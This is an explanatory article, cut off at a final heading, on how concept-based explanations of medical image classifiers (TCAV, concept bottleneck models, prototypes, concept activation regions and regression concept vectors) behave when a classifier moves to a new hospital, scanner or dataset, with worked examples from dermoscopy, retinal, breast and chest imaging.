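# Concept-based explanations of medical image classifiers when the hospital or dataset changes

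## Concept explanations and what changes at a new hospital

A concept-based explanation describes in clinical terms how a medical image classifier reaches its output. The classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph or scan and returns a score for each possible diagnosis. The explanation lists features a clinician would look for in the image, such as a blue-whitish veil over a mole or spikes at the edge of a breast mass, and gives the importance of each. Both the classifier and the explanation are built from particular collections of images, but a hospital that adopts them has its own cameras, patients and labelling habits.

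Suppose a skin clinic uses a melanoma classifier. Its doctors photograph moles through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that rests on the skin. For one mole, the classifier returns a high melanoma score with the explanation "blue-whitish veil". *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik et al., 2020) describes this veil as an irregular, structureless blue patch with a whitish haze over it, and cites an older clinical study that rated it the most useful single sign of melanoma. A second clinic then adopts the classifier but uses a camera that renders blues slightly differently. High scores still come with the explanation "blue-whitish veil", but the doctors cannot tell from it whether the network is still responding to veils.

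Changing the camera can change a classifier's labels for individual lesions even when its overall performance stays about the same. Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, photographed about 600 suspicious lesions with three smartphones, each with the same type of dermoscopic lens, and ran the images through a classifier made by the company Skin Analytics. Images from the two iPhones received the same label for 72.9% of lesions, but images from the iPhone 6S and the Samsung matched for only 60.3%. Some of the lesions whose labels differed probably had scores close to a decision threshold, where a small change flips the label. Yet the classifier distinguished basal cell carcinomas from other biopsied lesions about equally well on all three phones, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90. The AUROC is the probability that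 a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen case without the disease (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The study did not examine explanations, but if a lesion's label can depend on the phone, the reasons behind the label can too, and the AUROC would not reveal this.

### Concepts inside a neural network

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an image is the image's activation at that layer. It often has many thousands of entries, none of which carries a label such as "veil". A concept is a feature that clinicians name and can mark as present or absent in an image. Concept-based methods connect activations to concepts, and they differ mainly in when they make this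 connection.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how to link a concept to a network that has already been trained. An analyst collects examples of the concept, say fifty dermoscopic images with a veil, along with a set of other images, and records the activations of every image at one layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the veil images. To test whether the concept matters for a melanoma diagnosis, the analyst calculates whether a small step along the CAV would raise the melanoma output for each melanoma image. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would. The network needs no retraining, and the concept can be one its designers never considered. However,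 the procedure always returns some direction, even from a random set of images, so Kim and colleagues repeat it many times, typically 500, against different random images and reject concepts whose scores do not differ consistently from 0.5.

A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write it as f(g(x)), where g predicts a value for each concept from the image x, and f computes the diagnosis from those values alone. Their model for knee X-rays predicts ten features that radiologists use to grade arthritis, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and computes the grade from the ten numbers. The image can therefore affect the grade only through those numbers. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct its value and get a new grade. Training such a model requires images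 labelled with the concepts. Koh and colleagues also caution that such a correction changes the model's value for the concept and does not show what would happen if the knee itself changed.

Other models explain their predictions by comparing the image with stored examples, known as prototypes. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) developed a breast-mass classifier that learns small pieces of training images, each typical of one kind of edge: spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards), indistinct, or circumscribed (sharply bounded). For a new mass, the network computes 512 activations at each position on a 14 by 14 grid and measures how far each position's activations are from each prototype. A short distance raises the score for that prototype's kind of edge, and the network computes the likelihood of malignancy from these scores. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025)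 point out in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* that a radiologist can check the comparison by eye, judging whether the mass looks like the examples beside it.

### Five kinds of domain shift

Domain shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) sort these differences by where they arise in the process that leads from patient to label. They write Z for the patient's actual anatomy, X for the image a device makes of it, and Y for the label the model should predict. P(Z) is the distribution of anatomies, and P(X\|Z) is the distribution of images for a given anatomy.

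| Kind of shift | What differs | Imaging example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The anatomy of the people examined, P(Z) | Developers train a brain-scan model mostly on older patients; the hospital's patients are younger, and their brains differ in size and appearance |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is, P(Y) | One lesion in five in a research collection is a melanoma; in a screening clinic far fewer are |
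| Acquisition | How a device records the same anatomy, P(X\|Z) | Training scans come from a 3 tesla MRI scanner, the hospital's from a 1.5 tesla one |
| Manifestation | How the disease shows itself in the anatomy, P(Z\|Y) | Melanomas at the new clinic form a veil less often than those in the training data |
| Annotation | How people label the same image, P(Y\|X) | Senior radiologists label the scans at one centre, trainees at another |

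The second clinic's camera causes an acquisition shift, because it changes the picture but not the skin. *RadEdit* (2023), which stress-tests medical image models with edited images, also counts patient positioning and markings in the image as acquisition shift. Population and manifestation shift are easier to confuse with each other because both concern the anatomy, but only manifestation shift depends on the disease. Older brains look different from younger ones with or without a tumour, so a difference in age is a population shift.

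Real moves tend to combine several shifts. Both MRI examples in the table come from one case that Castro and colleagues describe, in which a tumour model moves from a research scanner and older patients to ordinary clinical use. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, compared retinal photographs from two camera models in a Brazilian dataset of 8,524 patients. Specialists had judged 18.6% of the Nikon images inadequate, against 8.8% of the Canon images, mostly because of the part of the eye that the picture covered. Any difference between the cameras in that dataset is therefore partly a difference in image quality, and Tang could not fully separate the two.

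Which shifts can occur also depends on where the label comes from. If Y is a biopsy result, the disease caused the lesion's appearance, and prevalence and manifestation can shift. If Y is a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", the dermatologist judged the lesion by its appearance, and labelling policy can shift. Concept labels nearly always come from someone looking at the image and writing "veil" or "no veil", so a concept can undergo annotation shift even where every diagnosis comes from a biopsy. For example, Lucieri and colleagues took their concept examples from two datasets that label streaks differently. Derm7pt distinguishes regular streaks, which suggest a benign mole, from irregular ones, which suggest melanoma, while PH² records only whether there are streaks.

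The prevalence of a concept also varies between datasets. Veils appear in 182 of the 823 derm7pt images that Lucieri and colleagues used, and in 36 of the 200 in PH². In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used a model to label concepts in ISIC 2020, a much larger public collection. Only 41 of its 33,126 images reached a veil value of 0.5. Automatic labels are a rough measure, but the difference is very large.

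The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If only prevalence has changed and the new proportions are known, developers can reweight the data or recalibrate the output. For acquisition shift, they can align the images and standardise their brightness. Castro and colleagues see no general correction for annotation or manifestation shift without strong assumptions about what changed, and annotation shift may force a hospital to relabel images. It can be hard to tell which shift has happened. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in image characteristics can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency, and recalibration for prevalence assumes that no other shift is present. The second clinic faces the same ambiguity if "veil" appears in many more explanations, because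 it may have more patients with veils or a camera that produces bluer images.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently, using the general machine-learning terms covariate, label, conditional and concept shift. The term "concept shift" is easy to misread when discussing concept-based explanations. Castro and colleagues match it to annotation shift, so the "concept" is the definition of the class to be predicted, not a visual feature such as a veil or bone spur.

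### Three claims in one explanation

The statement that a classifier classified a mole as malignant because of a blue-whitish veil contains three claims: that the model recognises the concept, that it uses the concept, and that the concept's name fits what the model detects. Any of these claims can become false when the model is used at a new hospital.

A model recognises a concept if something in it separates images with the concept from images without it. Recognition can fail even when the diagnosis stays accurate. Tang used one fixed network to turn retinal photographs into numbers, trained a small classifier for each condition on Canon images, and tested it on Nikon images. The AUROC for diabetic retinopathy was 0.940 on Canon and 0.946 on Nikon. For haemorrhage, a sign that an explanation of retinopathy might cite, it fell from 0.804 to 0.569, not far above chance. A hospital that checked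 only the diagnosis would have missed this drop. The margins of error for haemorrhage are wide and overlap slightly, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A model can also recognise a feature without using it. Koh and colleagues give the example of a network with two parallel outputs, one for the concepts and one for the diagnosis. It may predict bone spurs very well, yet editing the predicted bone spur does not change the diagnosis. Evidence that a model uses a feature has to involve the diagnosis output, as a TCAV score does. Rahman and colleagues object that even this score measures only an association. When veils and irregular pigmentation tend to occur in the same lesions, importance attributed to one may belong to the other.

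The name is the hardest of the three to check, because a model can separate veil images from others using something that merely accompanies veils. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how easily this happens with photographs of everyday objects. For a concept such as "horse", they trained an ordinary CAV and collected the horseless images that it mistook for horse images. They then trained a second CAV with these mistakes in place of the real horse images. Although CAVs of this second kind were trained without any examples of the concept, they told images with the concept from images without it with 74% accuracy, averaged over 148 concepts. The ordinary CAVs reached 81%, and guessing gives 50%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a CAV has captured the concept it is named after. The exact figures may not apply to dermoscopy, but the same problem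 can occur there.

In dermoscopy, the accompanying feature might be a colour tone. Suppose the direction named "veil" mostly tracks blueness. In the first clinic's images, hardly anything except a veil was that blue, so the name was adequate. If another camera gives every picture a bluish cast, ordinary moles shift along the same direction. The name is then wrong, even though the network may be exactly as sensitive to the direction as before. Reliance on colour is a realistic concern. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier audit of five dermatology classifiers, which relied on pigmentation patterns, as dermatologists do, but also on colour balance and the texture of the background skin.

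### Stable and valid explanations

An explanation is stable if it stays the same, within noise, on data from another source. It is valid if it correctly describes what the model recognises and uses on the images in question. Stability is much easier to measure because it only requires running the same method on data from both sources, whereas validity requires some independent knowledge of what the model is doing.

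When a classifier moves to another hospital, its weights stay the same, but the features it relies on can change. How strongly a feature affects the output of a non-linear network depends on what else is in the image, and a new site may bring in features that were absent before. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of a certified melanoma network whose scores rose when surgeons had drawn on the skin around the lesion. Its specificity, the share of benign lesions correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. If the first clinic never marks lesions and the second always does, ink will affect the scores at the second clinic. A valid explanation must then include ink and perhaps give the veil less importance. An explanation that still gives the veil the same weight is stable but misleads the doctors who read it. The method can report ink only if ink is on the list of concepts to test.

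An explanation may change because the analyst had too few concept examples or labelled them differently, so a change doesn't prove that the explanation tracks the model faithfully. A model's design can also keep one part of an explanation constant while another becomes less reliable. The breast-mass classifier applies a fixed weight to its score for each kind of edge, so a spiculated edge counts towards malignancy by the same rule in every hospital. But when Moffett and colleagues tested the classifier on images from two outside sources, its AUROC for recognising edges dropped from 0.95 to 0.63 on one and 0.70 on the other.

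### Three comparisons that answer different questions

A CAV explanation depends on the network, the concept examples, and the images to be explained. Experimenters can take any one of these from a new source and keep the other two, so the claim that an explanation "holds across datasets" means different things depending on which one they replaced.

Replacing only the images to be explained comes closest to what happens when a hospital installs a finished product, because the classifier and the CAV stay the same and the new hospital supplies the images. This comparison shows whether the classifier is as sensitive to the CAV's direction on the new images as it was on the old ones, but not whether that direction still represents the concept. With the bluish camera, for example, the TCAV score for "veil" could stay the same while the direction tracks a colour cast. Checking this would require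 a dermatologist to label veils in at least some of the new hospital's images.

Another way to test how far an explanation depends on whose images define the concept is to keep the classifier and the images to be explained, and recompute the CAV from another dataset's concept examples. Lucieri and colleagues did this with one melanoma network, computing CAVs separately from derm7pt and PH². They set aside the PH² concepts that the linear classifiers could barely separate. The rest influenced the melanoma score in the direction that dermatology textbooks would predict, as they had with derm7pt. Agreement on whether a concept raises or lowers the score is a lenient test, however. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) compares the vectors themselves, for chest X-ray findings in two American collections, NIH and CheXpert. It uses cosine similarity,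 which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between the two collections was 0.41, well above the value for random vectors, while averaged vectors from within a single collection reached about 0.97. Neither experiment shows how a classifier behaves on a new hospital's patients, because only the definition of the concept has changed.

The most ambitious comparison is to train a new model on another dataset and check whether it relies on the same concepts. Rahman and colleagues generated artificial skin images with adjustable controls for individual concepts, and showed them to 15 melanoma classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and six trained on another public collection, HAM10000. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma logit, the raw score before its conversion to a probability, in all 21 classifiers, by an average of 3.12 in one group and 4.01 in the other.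 The effect of regression structures, which are pale or grey-blue areas within a lesion, did not carry over to the second dataset. The pigmentation control also changed the veil in the images, even more than it changed the pigmentation, so the response that carried over was to the combined changes.

Such a result is evidence about whether different training data lead models to similar features. It can't replace testing one installed classifier on a new hospital's images, because a classifier trained elsewhere may have learned something else. A CAV is also a direction in one network's activations, and it has no meaning in another network, which arranges its activations differently. The analyst therefore has to compute a new CAV for each model. If the explanations then differ, the second model may use the veil less, or its CAV may capture the veil less well.

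## How a TCAV score is computed and how new images can change it

The TCAV score of an installed classifier can change at a new hospital even though the network and the CAV stay the same. The score depends on how the network responds to a small step along the CAV from each image's activation, and that response can vary with the activation. In some networks, everything after the chosen layer is linear, so the response is the same for every image and a new hospital's images cannot change the score.

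### The calculation

Kim and colleagues split the network at one layer. The first part, f, turns an image x into its activation f(x), and the second part, h, turns that activation into the logit for the class being studied, such as melanoma. Computing the TCAV score takes five steps.

1. The analyst records f(x) for the concept examples and for a set of random images.
2. The analyst fits the linear classifier, which consists of weights v and a constant b. Ideally, v·f(x) + b is positive for every concept example and negative for every random image. Scaled to length 1, v is the CAV.
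3. For each image of the class, the analyst computes the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

   S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

   The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit rises with each number in the activation. The dot product multiplies each rate by the matching entry of v and adds up the results.
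4. The analyst counts the positive derivatives:

TCAV score = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)
5. The analyst repeats steps 1 to 4 with new random images and compares the scores with 0.5 in a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests.

The separation in step 2 is usually 80 to 95% accurate, according to Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) in *Explaining Explainability*. They also show that CAVs for the same concept in different layers affect the network differently, and they recommend computing CAVs in several layers. A comparison between hospitals therefore has to use the same layer at both.

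The type of linear classifier also affects how much the score varies. A support vector machine sets its boundary based on the few images closest to that boundary, so a different random set can noticeably change the CAV's direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the random images from that of the concept examples. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on melanoma classifiers, using concept examples from derm7pt. For a ResNet-50, a common image network, the standard deviation of the score across repeated runs averaged 0.27 with support vector machines and 0.11 with the simpler method.

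The t-test in step 5 accounts for this variation between CAVs, but not for variation between samples of patients. The PH² collection, for example, contains 40 melanomas. A score of 0.8 from 40 images has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 0.06, so another 40 melanomas from the same clinic could easily give 0.7 or 0.9. A hospital needs to allow for this sampling variation before it attributes a difference in scores to its scanner.

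### The original medical example

Kim and colleagues applied the method to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on signs such as microaneurysms (small bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. To compare them, Kim and colleagues could use images of the other signs instead of random images in step 2, which gives a CAV for what distinguishes one sign from the rest.

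At grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors associate with that grade and low for an unrelated sign. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a fairly high score. This fitted a known error of the network, which often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1. The example showed that a TCAV score could help explain a mistake, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether the scores would be the same at another hospital.

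### How a scanner can change the score

A network with only two activations, a₁ and a₂, is enough to show how new images alter the score. Suppose its output is

h(a) = relu(a₁) − 0.5·a₂

where relu, a common non-linear function between layers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let the CAV for "veil" be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If a₁ is positive, the output rises one for one with it and the gradient is (1, −0.5). If a₁ is negative, a small change in it has no effect, and the gradient is (0, −0.5).

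| Value of a₁ | Gradient | Derivative along the CAV | Images at hospital A | Images at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 | 8 | 3 |
| Negative | (0, −0.5) | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 2 | 7 |

Ten melanoma images at hospital A have a₁ values of −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. Eight are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Hospital B photographs the same ten lesions with a scanner that lowers each a₁ value by 0.6. Only three values remain positive, so the score falls to 0.3 even though the network and the CAV are unchanged.

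The score of 0.3 correctly shows that, at hospital B, a small step along this CAV lowers the melanoma output for most images. But a doctor could read it as "veils now count against melanoma" only if (0.6, 0.8) still pointed towards veils in this scanner's images. It would be more useful to know that the scanner has shifted most images past the point where relu cuts off a₁, a shift that a brightness correction might reverse.

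A change in patients' anatomy or in the appearance of the disease can move activations, just as a change of scanner can. Annotation shift changes which images the analyst counts, since step 4 includes every image labeled "melanoma". A change in prevalence has no systematic effect on the score, because the score uses images of only one class. However, a clinic with few melanomas will get a noisier score.

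Kim and colleagues showed with everyday photographs that different images can change the scores of a fixed network. They altered two images, one of them essentially random noise, so that the network classified both as zebras with at least 99% confidence. The "striped" scores for these images had a different distribution from those for ordinary zebra photographs. They suggested recording the usual distribution of scores for each class and raising an alert when scores for new images depart from it. A hospital could use the same check on images from a new scanner, provided that the score can change.

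### Scores that cannot change

Without relu, the output in the example is a₁ − 0.5·a₂. The gradient is then (1, −0.5) everywhere, and the derivative is +0.2 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 1 at both hospitals, even though the scanner still lowers every melanoma output by 0.6, which could change some diagnoses.

Aslam and colleagues prove the general case, in which the part of the network after the chosen layer is h(a) = w·a + b. Its gradient is w for every image, so every derivative equals w·v. The score is therefore 1 if w·v is positive and 0 otherwise, for any set of images. Using the predicted probability instead of the logit doesn't change the score in a two-class model, because the probability always rises with the logit and the derivative keeps the same sign.

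Many image classifiers end by averaging each feature over all positions in the image (average pooling) and computing the logits from these averages with one linear layer. Aslam and colleagues give ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three widely used families of networks, as examples. Averaging is linear, so the problem also affects the layer just before the averaging. Rahman and colleagues encountered it there in their melanoma classifiers. When they ran the TCAV implementation in Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, with its default settings on the last block of each network, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

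Two hospitals that compared such scores would find perfect agreement, but the agreement would follow from the algebra and would hold for any images, including non-medical ones. Averaging over repeated runs can hide the problem. If 70% of the CAVs in step 5 give a score of 1 and the rest give 0, the average of 0.7 looks like an ordinary result, although all the variation comes from the random images used to fit the CAVs and none from the patients. An analyst has to look at the individual runs to see this.

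The obvious remedy is to choose an earlier layer, with non-linear steps after it. But Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers separate complex concepts, such as objects, more accurately in later layers. Simple concepts, such as colours, are easy to separate throughout the network. The layers where a complex clinical sign is easiest to find may therefore be those whose scores cannot change when the images come from a new hospital.

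Moving back a few layers may also change the scores little. Aslam and colleagues compared scores at the average-pooling layer with scores from earlier layers, computing each CAV as a difference of averages. In a ResNet-50 trained on dermoscopic images, the scores differed by only about 0.01 on average three blocks back, and by 0.12 five blocks back. In a DenseNet, the difference was already 0.45 at the second layer back. Because scores near the end of the network usually agree, they recommend calculating them at the average-pooling layer, where a single dot product replaces a pass through the network for every image. This saves time when examining one model, but it makes the result useless for comparing hospitals.

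### What the score leaves out

Kim and colleagues note that the score uses only the sign of each derivative and that a different measure could include its size. In the example with relu, the average derivative at hospital A is only 0.08, because the two negative values are twice the size of the eight positive ones, even though the score of 0.8 suggests a strong positive influence. If every derivative at A were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.8.

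Ignoring the derivative's size also makes the score unstable for concepts that hardly matter. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that a derivative near zero can change sign when the CAV moves very slightly, which changes whether the image counts toward the score. If the true derivative is zero, collecting more concept examples makes the CAV more precise, but the sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative. A borderline concept could therefore appear to matter at one hospital and not at another because the analysts used different random images.

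The usual protection is to average the scores from several CAVs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes an average near 0.5 as a sign that the concept has no consistent effect. But the average can be near 0.5 because half of the images respond positively in every run, which means the network responds to the concept differently in two groups of patients. It can also be near 0.5 because all the images respond positively in half of the runs, which means the CAV is too uncertain to show how the concept affects the prediction.

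Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

score = average over the images of Φ(κ·S(x)/τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the uncertainty in the derivative from estimating the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A derivative of zero counts as one half. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, if errors are normally distributed, as the paper assumes. This reduces the sudden flips, but it measures confidence in the sign more than the strength of the effect, since even a tiny positive derivative counts as nearly 1 once there are enough concept examples. It also doesn't solve the problem of linear last layers, because when every image has the same gradient, S and τ are the same for every image.

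The score also does not measure how often the concept occurs. The derivative describes how the model's melanoma output would change if an activation moved towards "veil", so it can be positive even for a melanoma without a veil. If veils became half as common in a clinic's melanomas, the TCAV score could stay the same.

### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the direction with a region. They argue that images with a concept need not all lie on one side of a flat boundary. For example, a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows may place the two striped animals in separate clusters, with the plain ones between them. The network then separates striped images from plain ones, but no single direction leads from "not striped" to "striped".

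To find the region, they measure how close an activation a is to the examples with and without the concept:

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, a⁺) − average of κ(a, a⁻)

In this formula, a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations of the two sets of examples, and κ is a function that is large when two activations are close together and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows (unrelated to the κ of Schnoor and colleagues). A positive ρ means that examples with the concept predominate nearby. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the boundary with a support vector classifier that uses the same κ, so the boundary can curve. The score for a class, which they call TCAR, is the share of its images whose activations fall inside the region.

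This calculation does not use the diagnosis output, so TCAR can change even if the last layers are linear. Suppose the region for "veil" in the ten-image example covers every activation with a₁ above 0.25. It contains six images at hospital A and three at hospital B, so TCAR falls from 0.6 to 0.3 with either version of the output. TCAR therefore measures whether the network recognises a concept, not whether the concept affects the diagnosis. Here the scanner caused the fall by moving the activations, but the fall would look the same if B's patients had fewer veils. If a scanner moved the activations far from all the examples, ρ would be close to zero, but the support vector classifier would still assign each image to one side of the boundary.

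Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of each class's images that had the concept. In a classifier of bird species, the correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV, and TCAV wrongly linked yellow wings to American crows. The test favours TCAR because it is based on how often a concept occurs, which TCAV is not designed to measure. The bird classifier also has only one linear layer after the layer they examined, which limits what TCAV can show there.

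They also tested TCAR under a domain shift, by cutting the birds out of the test images and placing them on random backgrounds. The correlation dropped only from 0.86 to 0.82. This is encouraging for changes in the background, but a scanner's colour tone also alters the lesion itself, which this test did not cover.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe a way to include the diagnosis again. At any activation, the gradient of ρ points towards more of the concept, so it can replace the fixed CAV in the derivative. Each image then has its own direction, so the derivative can differ between images even when the last layer is linear.

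### Regression concept vectors

Many clinical features vary by degree, so sorting them into present and absent discards information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, instead use a measurement for each image, such as the average area of the cell nuclei in a tissue sample. They fit a least-squares linear regression that predicts the measurement c from the activation, c ≈ v·f(x). The weights v are the regression concept vector, which points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. The directional derivative along v then shows whether larger nuclei would raise or lower the tumour output.

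Graziani and colleagues also replace the count of positive derivatives with a score they call Br:

Br = R² × (mean of the derivatives / standard deviation of the derivatives)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains, so multiplying by it gives a score near zero to a concept that the network barely represents. In the relu example with (0.6, 0.8) as the vector, the mean of the derivatives divided by their standard deviation is 0.33 at hospital A and −0.80 at hospital B, before multiplication by R². Br depends on the relative sizes of the derivatives, but doubling all of them would leave it unchanged. It therefore measures how consistent an effect is across images and cannot show whether the effect is large.

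At a linear last layer, Br is undefined if the output is a logit, because all the derivatives are equal and their standard deviation is zero. Graziani and colleagues used the predicted tumour probability p, for which the derivative at such a layer is p(1 − p) times a constant. The mean divided by the standard deviation then depends only on the predicted probabilities and, apart from its sign, is the same for every concept. Images from a new hospital could therefore change all the scores at once just because the network is more or less confident about them.

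They tested the method on a network that detects breast cancer in lymph node tissue, taking the nuclear measurements from 300 image patches in a separate dataset. Contrast within the nuclei, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. A second texture measure, the correlation between neighbouring pixels, pushed the output away from "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The regression failed to capture a third feature, the Euler coefficient, which describes the holes in a shape. Its TCAV scores still passed the significance test, but its Br was indistinguishable from zero because weighting by R² had filtered out a direction that was probably random.

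The value of −1 is partly a result of scaling, because Graziani and colleagues divide all the scores by the largest absolute score. If that largest score changed at a new hospital, all the other scaled scores would change too, so a comparison between sites needs the unscaled values. Graziani and colleagues suggest that unusual derivatives for individual images could reveal differences between hospitals or staining methods. They did not test this, and their training procedure standardised the stain colours to reduce such differences.

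## What happens when the concept examples come from another dataset

A new set of concept examples gives a new CAV, which can change the TCAV score even if the classifier and the images to be explained stay the same. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, new patients cannot affect the score, but a new CAV can still reverse the sign of w·v and move the score from 1 to 0. This matters in practice because analysts tend to save experts' time by using a public collection that already has concept labels, whichever hospital it came from.

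### One melanoma network and two collections

In 2020, Lucieri and colleagues checked whether a skin-lesion network uses the same concepts as dermatologists. They computed its CAVs separately from derm7pt and PH², so their results also give some evidence of how much the explanation depends on the dataset that defines the concepts. The network, an Inception v4 trained on 9,640 images, distinguishes melanomas, ordinary moles (naevi) and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are benign growths. It was one of seven networks that the RECOD Lab at the University of Campinas combined to get the best melanoma result in a 2017 challenge (an AUROC of 0.874).

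Both collections of concept examples contained melanomas and naevi, but one was much larger than the other. The pigment network listed in the table is a grid of brown lines. An even grid is called typical and suggests a naevus, while an uneven one is called atypical and can be a clue to melanoma.

| Concept | Images in derm7pt (of 823) | Images in PH² (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network | 335 | 84 |
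| Atypical pigment network | 216 | 116 |
| Streaks | 333 | 30 |
| Regression structures | 233 | 25 |
| Regular dots and globules | 300 | 54 |
| Irregular dots and globules | 390 | 59 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 182 | 36 |

For each concept, Lucieri and colleagues took images with and without the concept from the same collection, balanced the two groups, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. They repeated this on 20 random splits of the data, which gave 20 CAVs and 20 TCAV scores per concept. They also trained 50 random CAVs, each on 1,000 randomly labelled images of other kinds of lesion. They then used a t-test to compare the scores of the real and random CAVs.

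With derm7pt, every concept classifier did better than the random ones on validation images. Typical networks, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules raised the naevus output. Atypical networks, irregular streaks, regression structures, irregular dots and globules, and veils lowered it. These concepts had the opposite effects on the melanoma output, as a dermatologist would expect.

With PH², many concept classifiers were barely better than chance. Lucieri and colleagues blamed the small number of examples and left out every concept with a validation accuracy below 55%. The remaining concepts again had the expected signs for both naevi and melanomas. Two concepts labelled only in PH², asymmetry in two axes and three or more colours, also had the expected signs, and both raised the melanoma output.

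Leaving out the weak concepts limits what this agreement can show. A concept may have missed the cut-off because PH² has too few examples of it, or because the network does not separate it in PH² images. The second would be a real failure to carry over, but the cut-off removes such cases from the comparison. The dropped concepts are therefore undecided and should not count as agreement, so the result supports only the claim that the signs mostly matched among concepts the network could separate at least slightly in both collections.

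The cut-off is also low enough for some useless CAVs to pass. PH² has 25 images with regression structures, so a balanced set contains at most 50 images. Even with all 50 used for validation, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A classifier that had learned nothing would then reach 55% about a quarter of the time. Repeating the split 20 times does little to reduce this uncertainty because every split uses the same 25 lesions.

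Some of the matching signs also follow from others. The counts for typical and atypical networks in PH² add up to 200, the number of images, so every image has one or the other. A classifier for "typical" learns the same boundary as a classifier for "atypical", with the sides exchanged, so the two CAVs should have opposite signs whatever the neural network does. In derm7pt, 272 images have neither kind of network, so the CAV for "typical network" separates typical networks from a mixture of atypical and missing ones, rather than from atypical ones alone as in PH².

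### Different explanations from different photographs

A larger experiment with everyday photographs found much less agreement. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues applied three explanation methods to one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They used each method with labelled concepts first from ADE20k (19,733 images) and then from Pascal (10,103 images).

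The first method approximates the network's predictions by a weighted sum of the concepts present in an image. For cornfields, the most important concepts included field, plant and sky when the examples came from ADE20k, and tyre, sky and dog when they came from Pascal. The second method names individual units of the network after the concepts that activate them most strongly. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names with the two datasets, including one named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

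The third comparison used CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets. The CAVs separated their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal, but the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in nearly unrelated directions (average cosine similarity below 0.1). Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show how many concepts would have changed sign.

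They suspect that differences between the collections are the cause. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and the objects and backgrounds around them presumably differ too. Dermoscopic images are more alike than photographs of everyday scenes, so concept examples from another dataset may cause fewer problems in dermatology. However, medical collections have far fewer examples of each concept.

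Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept examples that resemble the network's training data. This makes sense for finding out what the network learned, because it formed its features on such images. But a hospital with a different camera also needs to know whether the resulting CAV separates its own images with veils from those without, which it can't tell from examples that resemble the training data. It can find out by testing that CAV on local images labelled by a dermatologist. If it replaces the CAV with a local one without this test, it won't know whether the original still worked.

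### The images without the concept

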